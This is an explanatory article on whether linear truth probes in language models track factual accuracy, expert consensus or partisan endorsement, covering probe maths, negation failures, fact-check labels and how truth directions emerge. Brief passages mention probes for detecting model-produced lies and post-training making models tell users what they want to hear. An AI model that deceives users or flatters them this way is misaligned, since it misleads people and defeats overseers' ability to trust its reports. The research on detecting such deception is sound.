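# Do truth probes in language models measure factual accuracy or partisan agreement on contested claims?

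## What a truth probe is and which statements it was built on

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing a sentence and scores how true the model represents that sentence to be. Researchers usually train the probe on sentences whose truth nobody disputes, such as statements about which country a city is in, and then apply it to other sentences.

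Some of those other sentences are politically disputed. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) uses "massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election" as an example of a statement that American conservatives and liberals would rate differently. The claim is contested in the sense that political camps disagree about it even though it has a factual answer (courts and election officials found no fraud on that scale). If a probe gives it a score of 0.9, the model may have absorbed a falsehood from its training text and represent it as a fact. The probe may also be responding to some other property, which accompanied truth in the sentences used to build the probe but does not here. A low score is no easier to interpret, because the evidence contradicts the claim and the liberal view is also that it is false.

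People want such probes because a model's answers are an unreliable guide to its latent knowledge, which is what the model internally represents as true. A working probe could expose a false answer even when no human can check it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the main difficulty as finding patterns in the model that still hold on questions whose answers human evaluators cannot verify.

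### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list for every token, mixing in information from the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) most closely examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

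A linear probe multiplies every entry of an activation by a weight and adds up the results. Poulis and colleagues write theirs as

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training statements, and w is the list of weights. The function σ converts the weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1. An activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and w is an arrow in that space. The weighted sum measures how far along the arrow the point lies. If true statements fall towards one end and false statements towards the other, the arrow is a truth direction.

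To score the sentence "The city of Paris is in France," a researcher has the model process it and copies out the activation at the last token from one layer, say the twelfth. The model isn't asked a question and doesn't generate an answer. Researchers usually choose the last token because each position in these models receives information only from earlier positions, so the last token is the first place where the whole sentence is available. If activations had three entries, this one might be (0.5, −1.2, 2.0) after subtracting the average. With weights of (1.0, −0.5, 0.8), the sum is 0.5 + 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.7, which σ converts to a score of 0.94. "The city of Paris is in Japan" might give (0.3, 1.4, −1.5), a sum of −1.6 and a score of 0.17. The arithmetic is the same with 4,096 entries.

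The usual measure of a probe's quality is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe separates the statements almost perfectly but scores the false ones higher. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the statements, so it can be high even when a probe score of 0.5 is a poor cutoff between true and false.

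### Two ways to fit the weights

Both standard recipes start from statements with labels, y = 1 for true and y = 0 for false. Logistic regression searches for the weights that make the known labels most probable. It starts from some w, computes p for every training statement, and adjusts w step by step to reduce the total of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

a penalty that grows quickly when the probe is confident and wrong.

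The other recipe needs no search. Average the activations of all the true statements, average those of all the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false), with the score p = σ(θ · h).

Marks and Tegmark (2024) call this a mass-mean probe in *The Geometry of Truth*. They prefer it because logistic regression can miss the direction along which the model represents truth. If the model represents a second feature along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to cancel the second feature's interference. This helps on the training data. The difference of means avoids the tilt and so stays closer to the truth direction. When new statements come from the same source as the training set, a correction can restore the tilt: p = σ(θ · Σ⁻¹h), where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries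 of the activations vary together within the true and within the false statements.

There is a consequence here for disputed claims. The tilt and the covariance correction can both deal only with features that vary in the training data. Sentences about cities hardly vary in which political camp would endorse them, so neither recipe has anything from which to learn to disregard partisan endorsement, should the model represent it at an angle to truth. (Other methods, contrast-consistent search among them, fit a probe with no labels at all.)

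### Cities, translations and numbers

Marks and Tegmark built most of their training sets from fixed templates, and later researchers have reused them heavily.

| Set | Statements | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,496 | The city of Denver is in Vietnam. | false |
| Cities, negated | 1,496 | The city of Boston is not in Australia. | true |
| Spanish–English translations | 354 | The Spanish word "uno" means "floor". | false |
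| Translations, negated | 354 | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | true |
| Larger than | 1,980 | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | false |
| Smaller than | 1,980 | Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. | true |

No political party has a position on any of these statements. Marks and Tegmark deliberately restricted their curated sets to simple, unambiguous and uncontroversial statements whose truth the models were very likely to grasp. This was a sensible way to study how a model represents truth without worrying about whether it had the facts right. But they acknowledge that nobody can use such statements to distinguish truth from closely related properties, such as being commonly believed or verifiable.

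An older collection, from *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), went through a similar filter. It contains 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, the researchers filled in sentences from reference tables and made the false ones by borrowing a value from another row. For example, one sentence gives hydrogen the atomic number 1 and another gives it 34. For the scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for facts "well known to humans" and for the opposite of each. Two people then checked the results, and the researchers removed 48 facts that at least one checker had questioned.

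Work on politics also trains probes on uncontroversial statements. Kozlowski and colleagues took important Wikipedia articles, used a language model to remove those on politically or socially controversial subjects, and drew their training statements from the rest. In one of their 4,596 pairs, the true statement is that *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film, and the false one is that it is a romantic comedy.

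### The case for a truth direction

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe, which makes it harder to say what it had picked up. Their test was strict for its time, though, because they trained on five topics and measured accuracy on the sixth. Averaged over topics, and at the best layer, the classifier labelled 71% of sentences correctly using activations from OPT-6.7b, a 2022 model from Meta, and 83% using those from Llama-2-7b. The same classifier reached only 54% using the output of BERT, an older and smaller language model, so the signal was not obvious from the wording. The signal was also not simply a measure of how common a sentence is. OPT-6.7b assigned "The Earth is flat" a far higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", yet the classifier scored the first at 0.03 and the second at 0.62.

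The results were weaker on 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b. Using the 28th layer, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64%. Azaria and Mitchell then raised the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.88, a value they chose using some of the sentences, and accuracy on the rest was 71%. Marks and Tegmark had the same problem, noting in an earlier version of their paper that many of their training sets did not determine where the cut-off should be. A score of 0.9 for the voter fraud claim is therefore hard to interpret without the same probe's scores for comparable statements, especially the claim's denial.

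Marks and Tegmark made a fuller case that models represent truth along a single direction. They first looked for where a Llama 2 model represents whether a statement is true. They gave it a prompt that ended with a statement that Chicago is in Canada and a request to label the statement TRUE or FALSE. Then they replaced the model's activations, one at a time, with those recorded when the city was Toronto. Replacing the activations at the statement's last word or at the full stop after it pushed the answer towards TRUE, which suggests that the model represents the truth of the whole statement at those positions.

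A mass-mean probe trained only on statements about cities and their negations also transferred to negated Spanish translations, with an accuracy of 0.96 in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 0.99 in the 70-billion version. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds a check that the original lacked, a classifier given only the wording of the statements. It scored 0.50 on the same transfer, no better than guessing. On number comparisons, a probe trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" scored 0.07 in the smaller model and 0.55 in the larger, and the wording-only classifier got every statement wrong. Presumably both had learned something like "the bigger number comes first", which is the pattern in true "larger than" statements and false "smaller than" statements.

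Transfer is only correlational evidence, so Marks and Tegmark also intervened on the model. While it processed a false statement, they added the vector θ to the activations at the end of the sentence and measured how far the model's answer moved. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. In the earlier version of the paper, the mass-mean direction from cities and negated cities scored 0.85 on Llama-2-13B, while the direction from logistic regression scored 0.37. This indicates that the model uses the mass-mean direction when it answers, at least to a good extent. However, a mass-mean direction fitted only on probable and improbable text, with no true or false statements, scored 0.68. The logistic regression direction fitted on the same text scored 0.05, so the problem does not affect every method, but the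 interventions separate truth from plausibility less cleanly than the transfer tests do.

To test whether the probe itself could have created the direction, Bao and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-8B's trained weights with random ones. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe then had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four with the trained weights. The probes therefore detect something the model learned in training.

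### Why the word "not" broke early probes

Soon after Azaria and Mitchell's paper appeared, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann showed that its classifiers failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest that the classifiers may have picked up on how closely the things in a statement are associated, rather than whether the statement is true. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France" both name two closely associated things, but only the first is true. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences cannot distinguish truth from close association, and it will mostly measure association if that produces the larger differences in the activations.

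Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a model with two directions, and found that it fitted several families of language models. Write G for a general truth direction and P for one that depends on polarity, that is, on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. The activation of a statement is then roughly

a = m + t·G + t·s·P,

where m is the average for statements of its kind, t is +1 for true and −1 for false, and s is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. True and false affirmative statements separate along G + P. For negated statements s changes sign, and they separate along G − P.

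The failure follows from simple algebra. A probe trained only on affirmative statements points along G + P. How well it separates true from false negated statements depends on the dot product (G + P) · (G − P), which equals |G|² − |P|². If P is longer than G, the product is negative and the probe classifies true negations as false. If they are equally long, the product is zero and the probe can't separate negations at all. The probe works on negations only if G is longer.

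All three cases occur inside a single model. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative city sentences at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, the AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 9%. The shares were about equal by layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction had the larger share in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. Results also vary between models. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negations in all six of their topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded in all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although they counted any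 AUROC above 0.5 as success.

To fix this, Bürger and colleagues train on affirmative and negated statements together and estimate G and P separately. Their classifier uses a statement's position along G and an estimate of its polarity. They report 93.8% accuracy on 52 scenarios in which a model itself produces lies. This fix was possible because negated statements are easy to generate. Inserting a "not" flips the label, which gives sentences for which association and truth differ. Doing the same for partisan endorsement would require false statements that a camp accepts and true statements that it rejects, and the standard datasets contain neither.

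Researchers still fit this estimator on the older statements. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect the trust that language models show, uses 1,416 training sentences, all about the locations of cities or the meanings of Spanish words. It fits the estimator once, on Qwen3-32B, and applies the resulting direction to 15 models. The direction separates held-out true and false statements in these models with AUROCs from 0.94 to 1.00.

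## What a probe score on a disputed claim could be measuring

A truth direction fitted on statements about cities and Spanish words assigns a score to any sentence, including "massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election". The meaning of that score depends on which property of sentences the direction tracks, and at least five properties fit the usual training data equally well.

### Five properties that agree about Paris

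People who build truth probes mostly hope to measure how well the evidence supports a claim. A high score would mean that what the model has learned makes the claim likely. A probe could instead track expert consensus, the position most specialists hold. Evidence and consensus usually agree, but specialists are sometimes wrong, and on some questions they have no common position.

A language model learns by predicting text, so it may also represent how often writers assert a claim and which writers assert it. For a contested claim, information about who asserts it is largely information about which political camp endorses it.

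The remaining candidate is human approval. In post-training, developers train a text-predicting model to give answers that people rate highly. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) write in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. If raters prefer one answer to a political question, the model may come to represent that answer as the approved one, and a probe could detect that approval.

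The table compares three claims. Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, made the health care claim on television, and the fact-checking website PolitiFact rated it false. The entries for the two camps are rough.

| Property | Paris is in France | Massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election | Under the health care law, everybody will have lower rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by evidence | yes | no | no |
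| Accepted by most experts | yes | no | no |
| Asserted by most of the training text | yes | unknown | unknown |
| Accepted by American liberals | yes | leans no | leans yes |
| Accepted by American conservatives | yes | leans yes | leans no |
| Approved in post-training | yes | probably no | unknown |

Liberals and conservatives do not differ in the Paris column. Both accept every true statement about a city's location and reject every false one, so "liberals would accept this" and "conservatives would accept this" each predict truth perfectly on the training set. A probe trained on that set could therefore be tracking truth or either camp's agreement.

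The algebra is the same as for the word "not". Suppose that a model represents evidence along a direction E and acceptance by liberals along a direction L, so that the activation of a statement is roughly

a = m + t·E + s·L,

where m is an average, t is +1 if the evidence supports the statement and −1 if it does not, and s is +1 if liberals accept it and −1 if they reject it. For cities, s always equals t. The difference between the average true and the average false activation is therefore 2(E + L), an equal blend of the two directions. Now apply this probe to a false claim that liberals accept, with t = −1 and s = +1. Its position along the probe is proportional to (E + L) · (L − E), which equals |L|² − |E|². If L is longer than E, the false claim scores on the true side. Adding rivers and chemical elements to the training set will not help, because s equals t for those too.

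This model is idealised, and a real language model may not have a clearly separated direction for what liberals accept. But it shows that a perfect result on held-out city statements is compatible with any mixture of E and L.

### Levinstein and Herrmann's argument

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), whose tests exposed the problem with "not", also argued in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that the difficulty goes deeper than negation. They reason that a labelled training set can include only statements that both the model and the researchers have enough information to determine are true or false. The researchers need this information because a probe learns to predict their labels. This excludes anything debatable, such as the claim that raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour will increase unemployment. Among the remaining statements, many properties coincide or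 nearly coincide with truth, including being true and commonly believed, being true and socially acceptable to assert, being accepted by the scientific community, and being believed by some particular person. A probe that tracked any of these would do very well on the test set.

They compare this to an image classifier trained on cows in grass and camels on sand, which may learn the background and then mistake a cow on a beach for a camel. The remedy for the classifier is to add photos of cows on beaches to its training data. Truth probes are harder to fix this way because researchers often can't confidently label the statements that would separate truth from common belief. If some labels are wrong because the researchers share a common misconception, a probe that follows common belief will score better than one that follows truth.

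In their experiments on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta with 33 billion parameters, probes trained on other topics correctly labelled 81% to 83% of scientific statements, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% of negated scientific statements. Adding the non-negated scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to between 53% and 60%.

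Later researchers largely fixed this failure by training probes on negated statements, which counts against one rival explanation, that the probes track how plausible the wording is. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability Llama-2-70B assigned to their wording, but the correlation was −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. A probe that tracked plausibility would therefore fail on negations, and the probes they trained on probable and improbable text did score below chance on some negated datasets.

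Common belief and acceptance by liberals both change value when a statement is negated, just as truth does. For example, most people believe that Paris is in France and disbelieve that Paris is not in France. Training on negated statements therefore does not rule out that a probe measures one of these properties instead of truth.

The argument shows only that a probe with good results on settled statements could be tracking either truth or something else. Some of the alternatives are more plausible than others. It is hard to see why a model would represent "true or ambiguous", another item on the list, as a single property. But knowing whether a claim is widely believed, and by whom, helps predict what people will write next. Knowing whether it is true can also help, and Levinstein and Herrmann themselves argue that a system trained only to predict text may track truth for this reason.

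One might hope to avoid labels altogether and look for a property that behaves logically, giving opposite values to a statement and its denial. This is the idea behind contrast-consistent search. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that far too many properties behave this way. Let x be a statement and P(x) the claim that x is commonly believed. Then

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1,

simply because the second event is the denial of the first. The same holds for any other P. Partisan endorsement is about as well behaved in practice, since a camp that accepts a statement will usually reject its denial.

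In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation a belief. It should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, be coherent, work the same way across subjects, and influence what the model writes. They defend starting with settled statements by comparing the task to interpreting an unknown language, where an interpreter starts with whether it is raining and leaves monetary policy for later. This seems like the right way to begin, but a representation of what most people believe could plausibly meet all four standards. A probe that meets them therefore still needs to be tested on claims that most people get wrong.

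### Crossing truth with political side

Such a test needs true and false claims from both sides. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (Chuai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of the two kinds that are easiest to overlook, true claims that suit conservatives and false claims that suit liberals. Fact-checkers upheld a 2022 claim that Tony Evers, the Democratic governor of Wisconsin, had distributed only a third of the state's COVID relief money. They rejected a 2018 claim that Bruce Rauner, the Republican governor of Illinois, had wasted $1 billion with his budget crisis.

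Suppose that a researcher collects many claims of all four kinds and a probe gives them these average scores (the numbers are invented):

| | Left-coded | Right-coded |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| False | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A claim is left-coded if liberals are the camp that tends to accept it, and right-coded if conservatives are. To find the effect of accuracy, compare true with false within each side and average the results:

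[(0.9 − 0.4) + (0.6 − 0.1)] / 2 = 0.5.

To find the effect of partisanship, compare left with right at each truth value:

[(0.9 − 0.6) + (0.4 − 0.1)] / 2 = 0.3.

The probe responds to both accuracy and partisan coding, and more strongly to accuracy. A cutoff of 0.5 would classify all four averages correctly, so a report of the probe's accuracy might hide the partisan effect completely. The effect matters when someone compares left-coded claims with right-coded ones. If scores within each of the four groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15 (ignoring the limits at 0 and 1), a true claim outscores a false one from the same side 99% of the time, but a true right-coded claim outscores a false left-coded one only 83% of the time.

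A probe can also look accurate without detecting truth at all. Suppose a test set has 100 true claims, 80 of them left-coded, and 100 false claims, 80 of them right-coded. A purely partisan probe, which labels every left-coded claim true and every right-coded claim false, gets 80 of the true claims and 80 of the false ones right. Its accuracy is 80% and its AUROC is 0.80. On a balanced set with 50 claims in each cell, the same probe gets 100 out of 200 right, which is no better than guessing. If 80 of the 100 true claims were right-coded and 80 of the 100 false ones left-coded, its accuracy would be 20%.

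A truth probe can also look partisan. On the unbalanced set, a perfect truth probe that gives 1 to every true claim and 0 to every false one averages 0.8 on left-coded claims and 0.2 on right-coded claims. Someone who looked only at these averages would report a large liberal bias, although the probe responds only to truth. Readers therefore need the results for all four cells (true and false claims on each side) to interpret either the accuracy figure or the gap between the sides.

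### Where the truth labels come from

Sorting claims into cells requires someone to decide which are true. For American politics, researchers often rely on PolitiFact. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), by the site's founder, describes how it rates claims. A writer researches a claim and recommends one of six ratings, from True down to Pants on Fire, and a panel of at least three editors decides. The ratings depend on omissions as well as literal truth. A statement that is partially accurate but leaves out important details is Half True, and one that contains an element of truth but ignores critical facts is Mostly False. The burden of proof is on the speaker, and the rating is based on the information available when the speaker made the claim.

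Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, turned these ratings into LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 short statements mainly from 2007 to 2016. Researchers later used it to test truth probes. Republicans made 5,687 of the statements and Democrats made 4,150, while 2,185, such as Facebook posts, have no party affiliation. The six labels appear roughly equally often, except for Pants on Fire, which is less common at 1,050 statements.

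Some of the labels in LIAR measure consistency rather than truth. They come from PolitiFact's Flip-O-Meter, which rates whether a politician has changed position on an issue. Wang merged these ratings into the truth scale, so that a complete change of position became "false" and no change became "true". A politician who switched to a correct view would be labeled "false". It is unclear how many entries this affects.

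The party field is also a poor measure of partisan endorsement, because it records who made a statement, not which side believes it. For example, Donald Rumsfeld, a Republican, claimed that wrestling was a favourite sport of Abraham Lincoln. PolitiFact rated the claim True, and Democrats presumably don't dispute it. To fill the four cells from fact-checks, researchers would need to ask people on both sides whether they accept each claim.

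A model may also lack information that the fact-checkers have. Buchholz (2023), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of GPT-3 in Detecting False Political Statements*, gave an OpenAI model the claim that Bernie Sanders voted against the Brady Bill, a law requiring background checks for gun buyers. PolitiFact had rated the claim mostly true, but the model labelled it false and generated an explanation that Sanders had voted for the bill in 1993. If that error is also present in the model's activations, an accurate probe should give the claim a low score, which would count as a probe error under the dataset's label. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, treat this as a general flaw in probing research, because labels reflect what people know while the probe is supposed to recover what the model has learned. The two can differ even for the location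 of a city such as Bissau.

Wang checked a sample of PolitiFact's reports and found that readers of a finished report agreed with its verdict at 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People who have just read one side's reasoning are likely to agree more than people who research a claim from scratch.

Comparisons between organisations are more informative. *Fact-Checking Fact Checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) matched 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had examined, and found only one conflicting verdict after adjusting for minor differences in the ratings. *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and found much less agreement in the middle of the scale than on plain truths and falsehoods. The two results are consistent if most disagreements are about degree. Wagner,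 who assessed PolitiFact for an international network of fact-checkers, recommended distinguishing more clearly between Half True and Mostly False. A probe study can avoid much of this disagreement by dropping the middle ratings, but it would then leave out many of the claims that people argue about most.

Fact-checkers do not choose political claims at random. PolitiFact looks for claims that are newsworthy and likely to spread, and according to its *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, its journalists also consider whether a statement seems misleading or sounds wrong. They try to check both parties without keeping count, but more often check the party in power and people who repeatedly make misleading statements. Holan (2018) argues in *PolitiFact is not biased* that PolitiFact follows inaccurate statements wherever they come from, and will check one party more if that party makes more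 of them.

Chuai and colleagues measured the resulting pattern in 35,014 fact-checks that PolitiFact and Snopes published between 2008 and 2023. They searched each statement for the names of 3,703 politicians. Compared with true statements, false ones were 88.1% more likely to mention Democrats and 26.5% less likely to mention Republicans. These figures describe whom the statements mention, not who made them. False statements that mentioned politicians were also more likely to favour Republicans, so many of them were presumably attacks on Democrats.

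Chuai and colleagues describe the two main explanations. One is a real difference in accuracy. Several studies have found that Americans on the right believe and share more misinformation than those on the left. The other is biased selection, in which fact-checkers look harder for falsehoods on one side. Published ratings cannot show which explanation is right. Suppose that politicians of each party make 1,000 checkable statements, of which 200 are false, and that fact-checkers examine a fifth of the Republicans' false statements and a tenth of everything else. They will publish 80 true and 20 false statements by Democrats, and 80 true and 40 false statements by Republicans, so the share of falsehoods will be 20% for Democrats and 33% for Republicans. Fact-checkers who examined a tenth of everything would publish the same shares if a third of Republican statements really were false. To tell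 the difference, someone would have to check a random sample of statements from both parties.

For testing a probe, the cause of the imbalance matters less than one might expect. Either way, truth and political side are correlated in the data, and a partisan probe can exploit the correlation. Either way, equal numbers in the four cells remove the advantage. (How much advantage LIAR offers is uncertain. Wang's neural network chose the right one of six labels 27.0% of the time from the text alone and 24.8% when it also had the speaker's party, but a classifier this weak may have missed a real pattern.)

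Biased ratings are a more serious problem than biased selection, because balancing cannot correct them. Suppose fact-checkers rate 100 right-coded claims, half of them true, and wrongly rate 10 of the true ones false. A perfect truth probe gives those 10 a score of 1, so the "false, right-coded" cell averages 10/60, or about 0.17, instead of 0. The probe then appears to favour conservatives, while a probe that shared the fact-checkers' lean would appear unbiased. The near-total agreement between PolitiFact and Snopes is some evidence against frequent errors of this kind, though the two could share a lean.

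### Claims that evidence cannot settle

PolitiFact does not check opinions, and a probe study should also exclude them from its accuracy figures. Whether a higher minimum wage increases unemployment is an empirical question, even if economists disagree about the answer. Whether the government should raise it is a normative question, which also depends on how much weight one gives to the people who gain and the people who lose. A truth probe gives a score to both kinds of claim, but a normative claim has no correct score to compare it with. A high score can then only reflect something else, such as how widely people hold the view or what the model learned in post-training.

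Attributing a normative claim to a political party turns it into a factual one. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) does this with claims from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German tool that lets voters compare their views with those of the parties. The version for the 2024 European elections contained 38 controversial policy claims, and the parties had stated whether they agreed with each one. The normative claim "There should be permanent border controls between EU member states" becomes "The AfD party is in favour of permanent border controls between EU member states", which the party's own answer settles. Researchers could use these factual claims to check whether a model knows what each camp believes before testing whether a truth probe responds to those beliefs.

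The boundary is sometimes unclear. PolitiFact gave its Pants on Fire rating to the claim by Rick Perry, a Republican, that Barack Obama "is a socialist". That verdict depends on facts about Obama's policies and also on what counts as socialism. Levinstein and Herrmann include "France is hexagonal" in their list of statements that nobody can safely label for a similar reason. *TruthEval* (2024), which presents a collection of statements for testing language models, reports that its Controversy category was not straightforward to label. The paper also rewrites some statements so that each category has a typical answer, which makes the data cleaner but may remove what made a statement controversial.

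A probe with only two outcomes has no category for such sentences, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose three. A statement counts as true if its probability given what the model has learned reaches a chosen threshold, false if the probability of its negation reaches a threshold, and neither if both probabilities fall short. They trained probes for all three classes on 16 open models and found a signal for "neither" that was distinct from those for true and false. They also point out that an ordinary probe's score of 0.5 is ambiguous, since the model may be uncertain or the probe may be unable to read it.

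This third class probably would not catch contested or normative claims, although Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give contested claims as a reason for it. Their "neither" examples contain invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A model's training data contains nothing about Staakess, whereas it contains thousands of pages for and against the minimum wage. Both kinds of claim can leave the two probabilities below their thresholds, but there is no reason to expect the same pattern of activations. Normative claims fit the scheme even less well. Nearly everyone who writes about slavery today condemns it, so a model may treat "slavery is wrong" as very well supported, and the probe would then classify the claim as true. Researchers have to read the claims and separate the factual from the normative before running the probe.

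### What people say and what they believe

Survey researchers face a related problem. When American pollsters ask factual questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president, Democrats and Republicans often give different answers. They may believe different things, or they may be answering to show support for their party.

Two studies in 2015 tested whether partisans believe the answers they give in surveys by giving them a reason to be accurate. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues offered small payments for correct answers and for admitting "don't know", and the gap between the parties' answers shrank sharply. In *You Cannot Be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna found that payments and on-screen appeals for accuracy both reduced partisan differences in answers about the economy. Prior, Sood and Khanna concluded that ordinary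 surveys measure a mixture of what partisans know and what they would like to be true.

Cheerleading does not seem to explain everything. In *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?*, Berinsky (2018) found little of it among people who endorsed political rumours, such as the one that Obama is a Muslim. Most appeared to believe what they said. The effect of the payments is also ambiguous, because someone who wants the money may report a sincere belief or may guess which answer the researchers have marked as correct.

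Economists have a more refined way to pay for sincerity. A person announces a probability x for some claim, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it turns out true and 1 − x² if it turns out false. If the person's real degree of belief is p, the expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)[1 − x²].

The expected payoff has slope 2(p − x) with respect to x, where x is the probability a person announces and p is the one they believe. The slope is zero only at x = p, so a person does best by announcing exactly what they believe. Herrmann and Levinstein explain why this method does not work for language models. Models cannot receive the money, and it might not affect their answers if they could. Herrmann and Levinstein give this as one reason to look at activations instead.

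Training a probe on labels optimizes the probe for accuracy, not the model. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the difference with a man who forecasts share prices using only the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. He makes excellent forecasts by reversing the advice, but they aren't what his uncle thinks. Similarly, if a model represents which camp would make a claim, and one camp's claims are more often false in the fact-checks used to train a probe, the probe could use that information to score claims fairly accurately even if the model doesn't represent any of them as true or false.

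## How training text produces a truth direction

Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, trains the model only to predict the next token, and the text has no labels for which sentences are true. It is therefore not obvious why a truth direction should exist. The explanation matters for contested claims because it determines whether the direction tracks evidence or something that only correlates with evidence on easy questions.

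In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn a truth direction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements in training text, and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most writers to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can raise the probability of the second, so tracking a text's reliability improves its predictions.

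### What a model gains by tracking reliability

To isolate the idea, Ravfogel and colleagues generated artificial sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. A readable equivalent would be "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Each subject has one correct attribute. Both attributes are correct with probability ρ; otherwise the program draws both at random from a list of |A| attributes. The sequences have no differences of style for the model to use.

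Consider how well a model that has memorised every correct attribute can predict the fourth token. If it ignores reliability, it should give the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A| and each of the others (1 − ρ)/|A|. If it knows that the sequence is true, it can predict the token with certainty. If it knows that the sequence is false, all attributes are equally likely and the loss is log |A|, so its average loss is (1 − ρ) log |A|. For a long list of attributes, the difference between the two losses approaches

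H2(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

The model's gain from tracking whether a sequence is true is the average number of bits needed to specify this. The gain is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. The incentive to track truth shrinks as falsehoods become rarer, but some remains as long as there are any falsehoods.

In this toy setting, the model has no access to the real world, and the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject in the data, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. If the program had paired France with Rome in 99% of its sequences, Rome would be the true answer, and a truth probe would give it a high score.

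### Comparing memory with the text

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a one-layer model detects a false sequence. When the model processes a subject, it adds the attribute stored for that subject to the activation and subtracts the subject. When it processes an attribute, it adds the subject stored for that attribute and subtracts the attribute. After "France, Paris", these terms cancel. After "France, Rome", they sum to Paris − France + Italy − Rome. The activation vector is therefore longer when the text conflicts with the associations stored in the model.

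Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales every activation to the same length, makes a linear probe possible. Before this step, a probe can't use the leftover terms because they differ for every false pair. Suppose the activation at the first attribute also has an entry of 1 for its position in the sequence and an entry of 1 for the token itself. For a true pair nothing else remains, so the length is √2 and rescaling turns the position entry into 1/√2, or 0.71. For a false pair there are four leftover terms, each of size ½ because the model averages over two tokens. The squared length is 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3, so the position entry becomes 1/√3, or 0.58. A probe can separate true from false by reading that one entry. The same rescaling makes the model's next prediction more confident after a true pair.

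The model learns these steps in two phases. With ρ at 0.99, it memorised the attributes within about 1,000 batches, then predicted them with near certainty even in false sequences. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, at around the same time as the model became less confident in false sequences. Rarer falsehoods delayed the truth direction, but it still emerged when only one sequence in a thousand was false. With no false sequences, the fully trained version of the model never developed a truth direction.

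### Evidence from news articles and real models

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether false event mentions cluster within articles, using 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked event mentions for factuality. Of the 71,274 mentions with a definite verdict, 2.09% were false. If false mentions were spread independently, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

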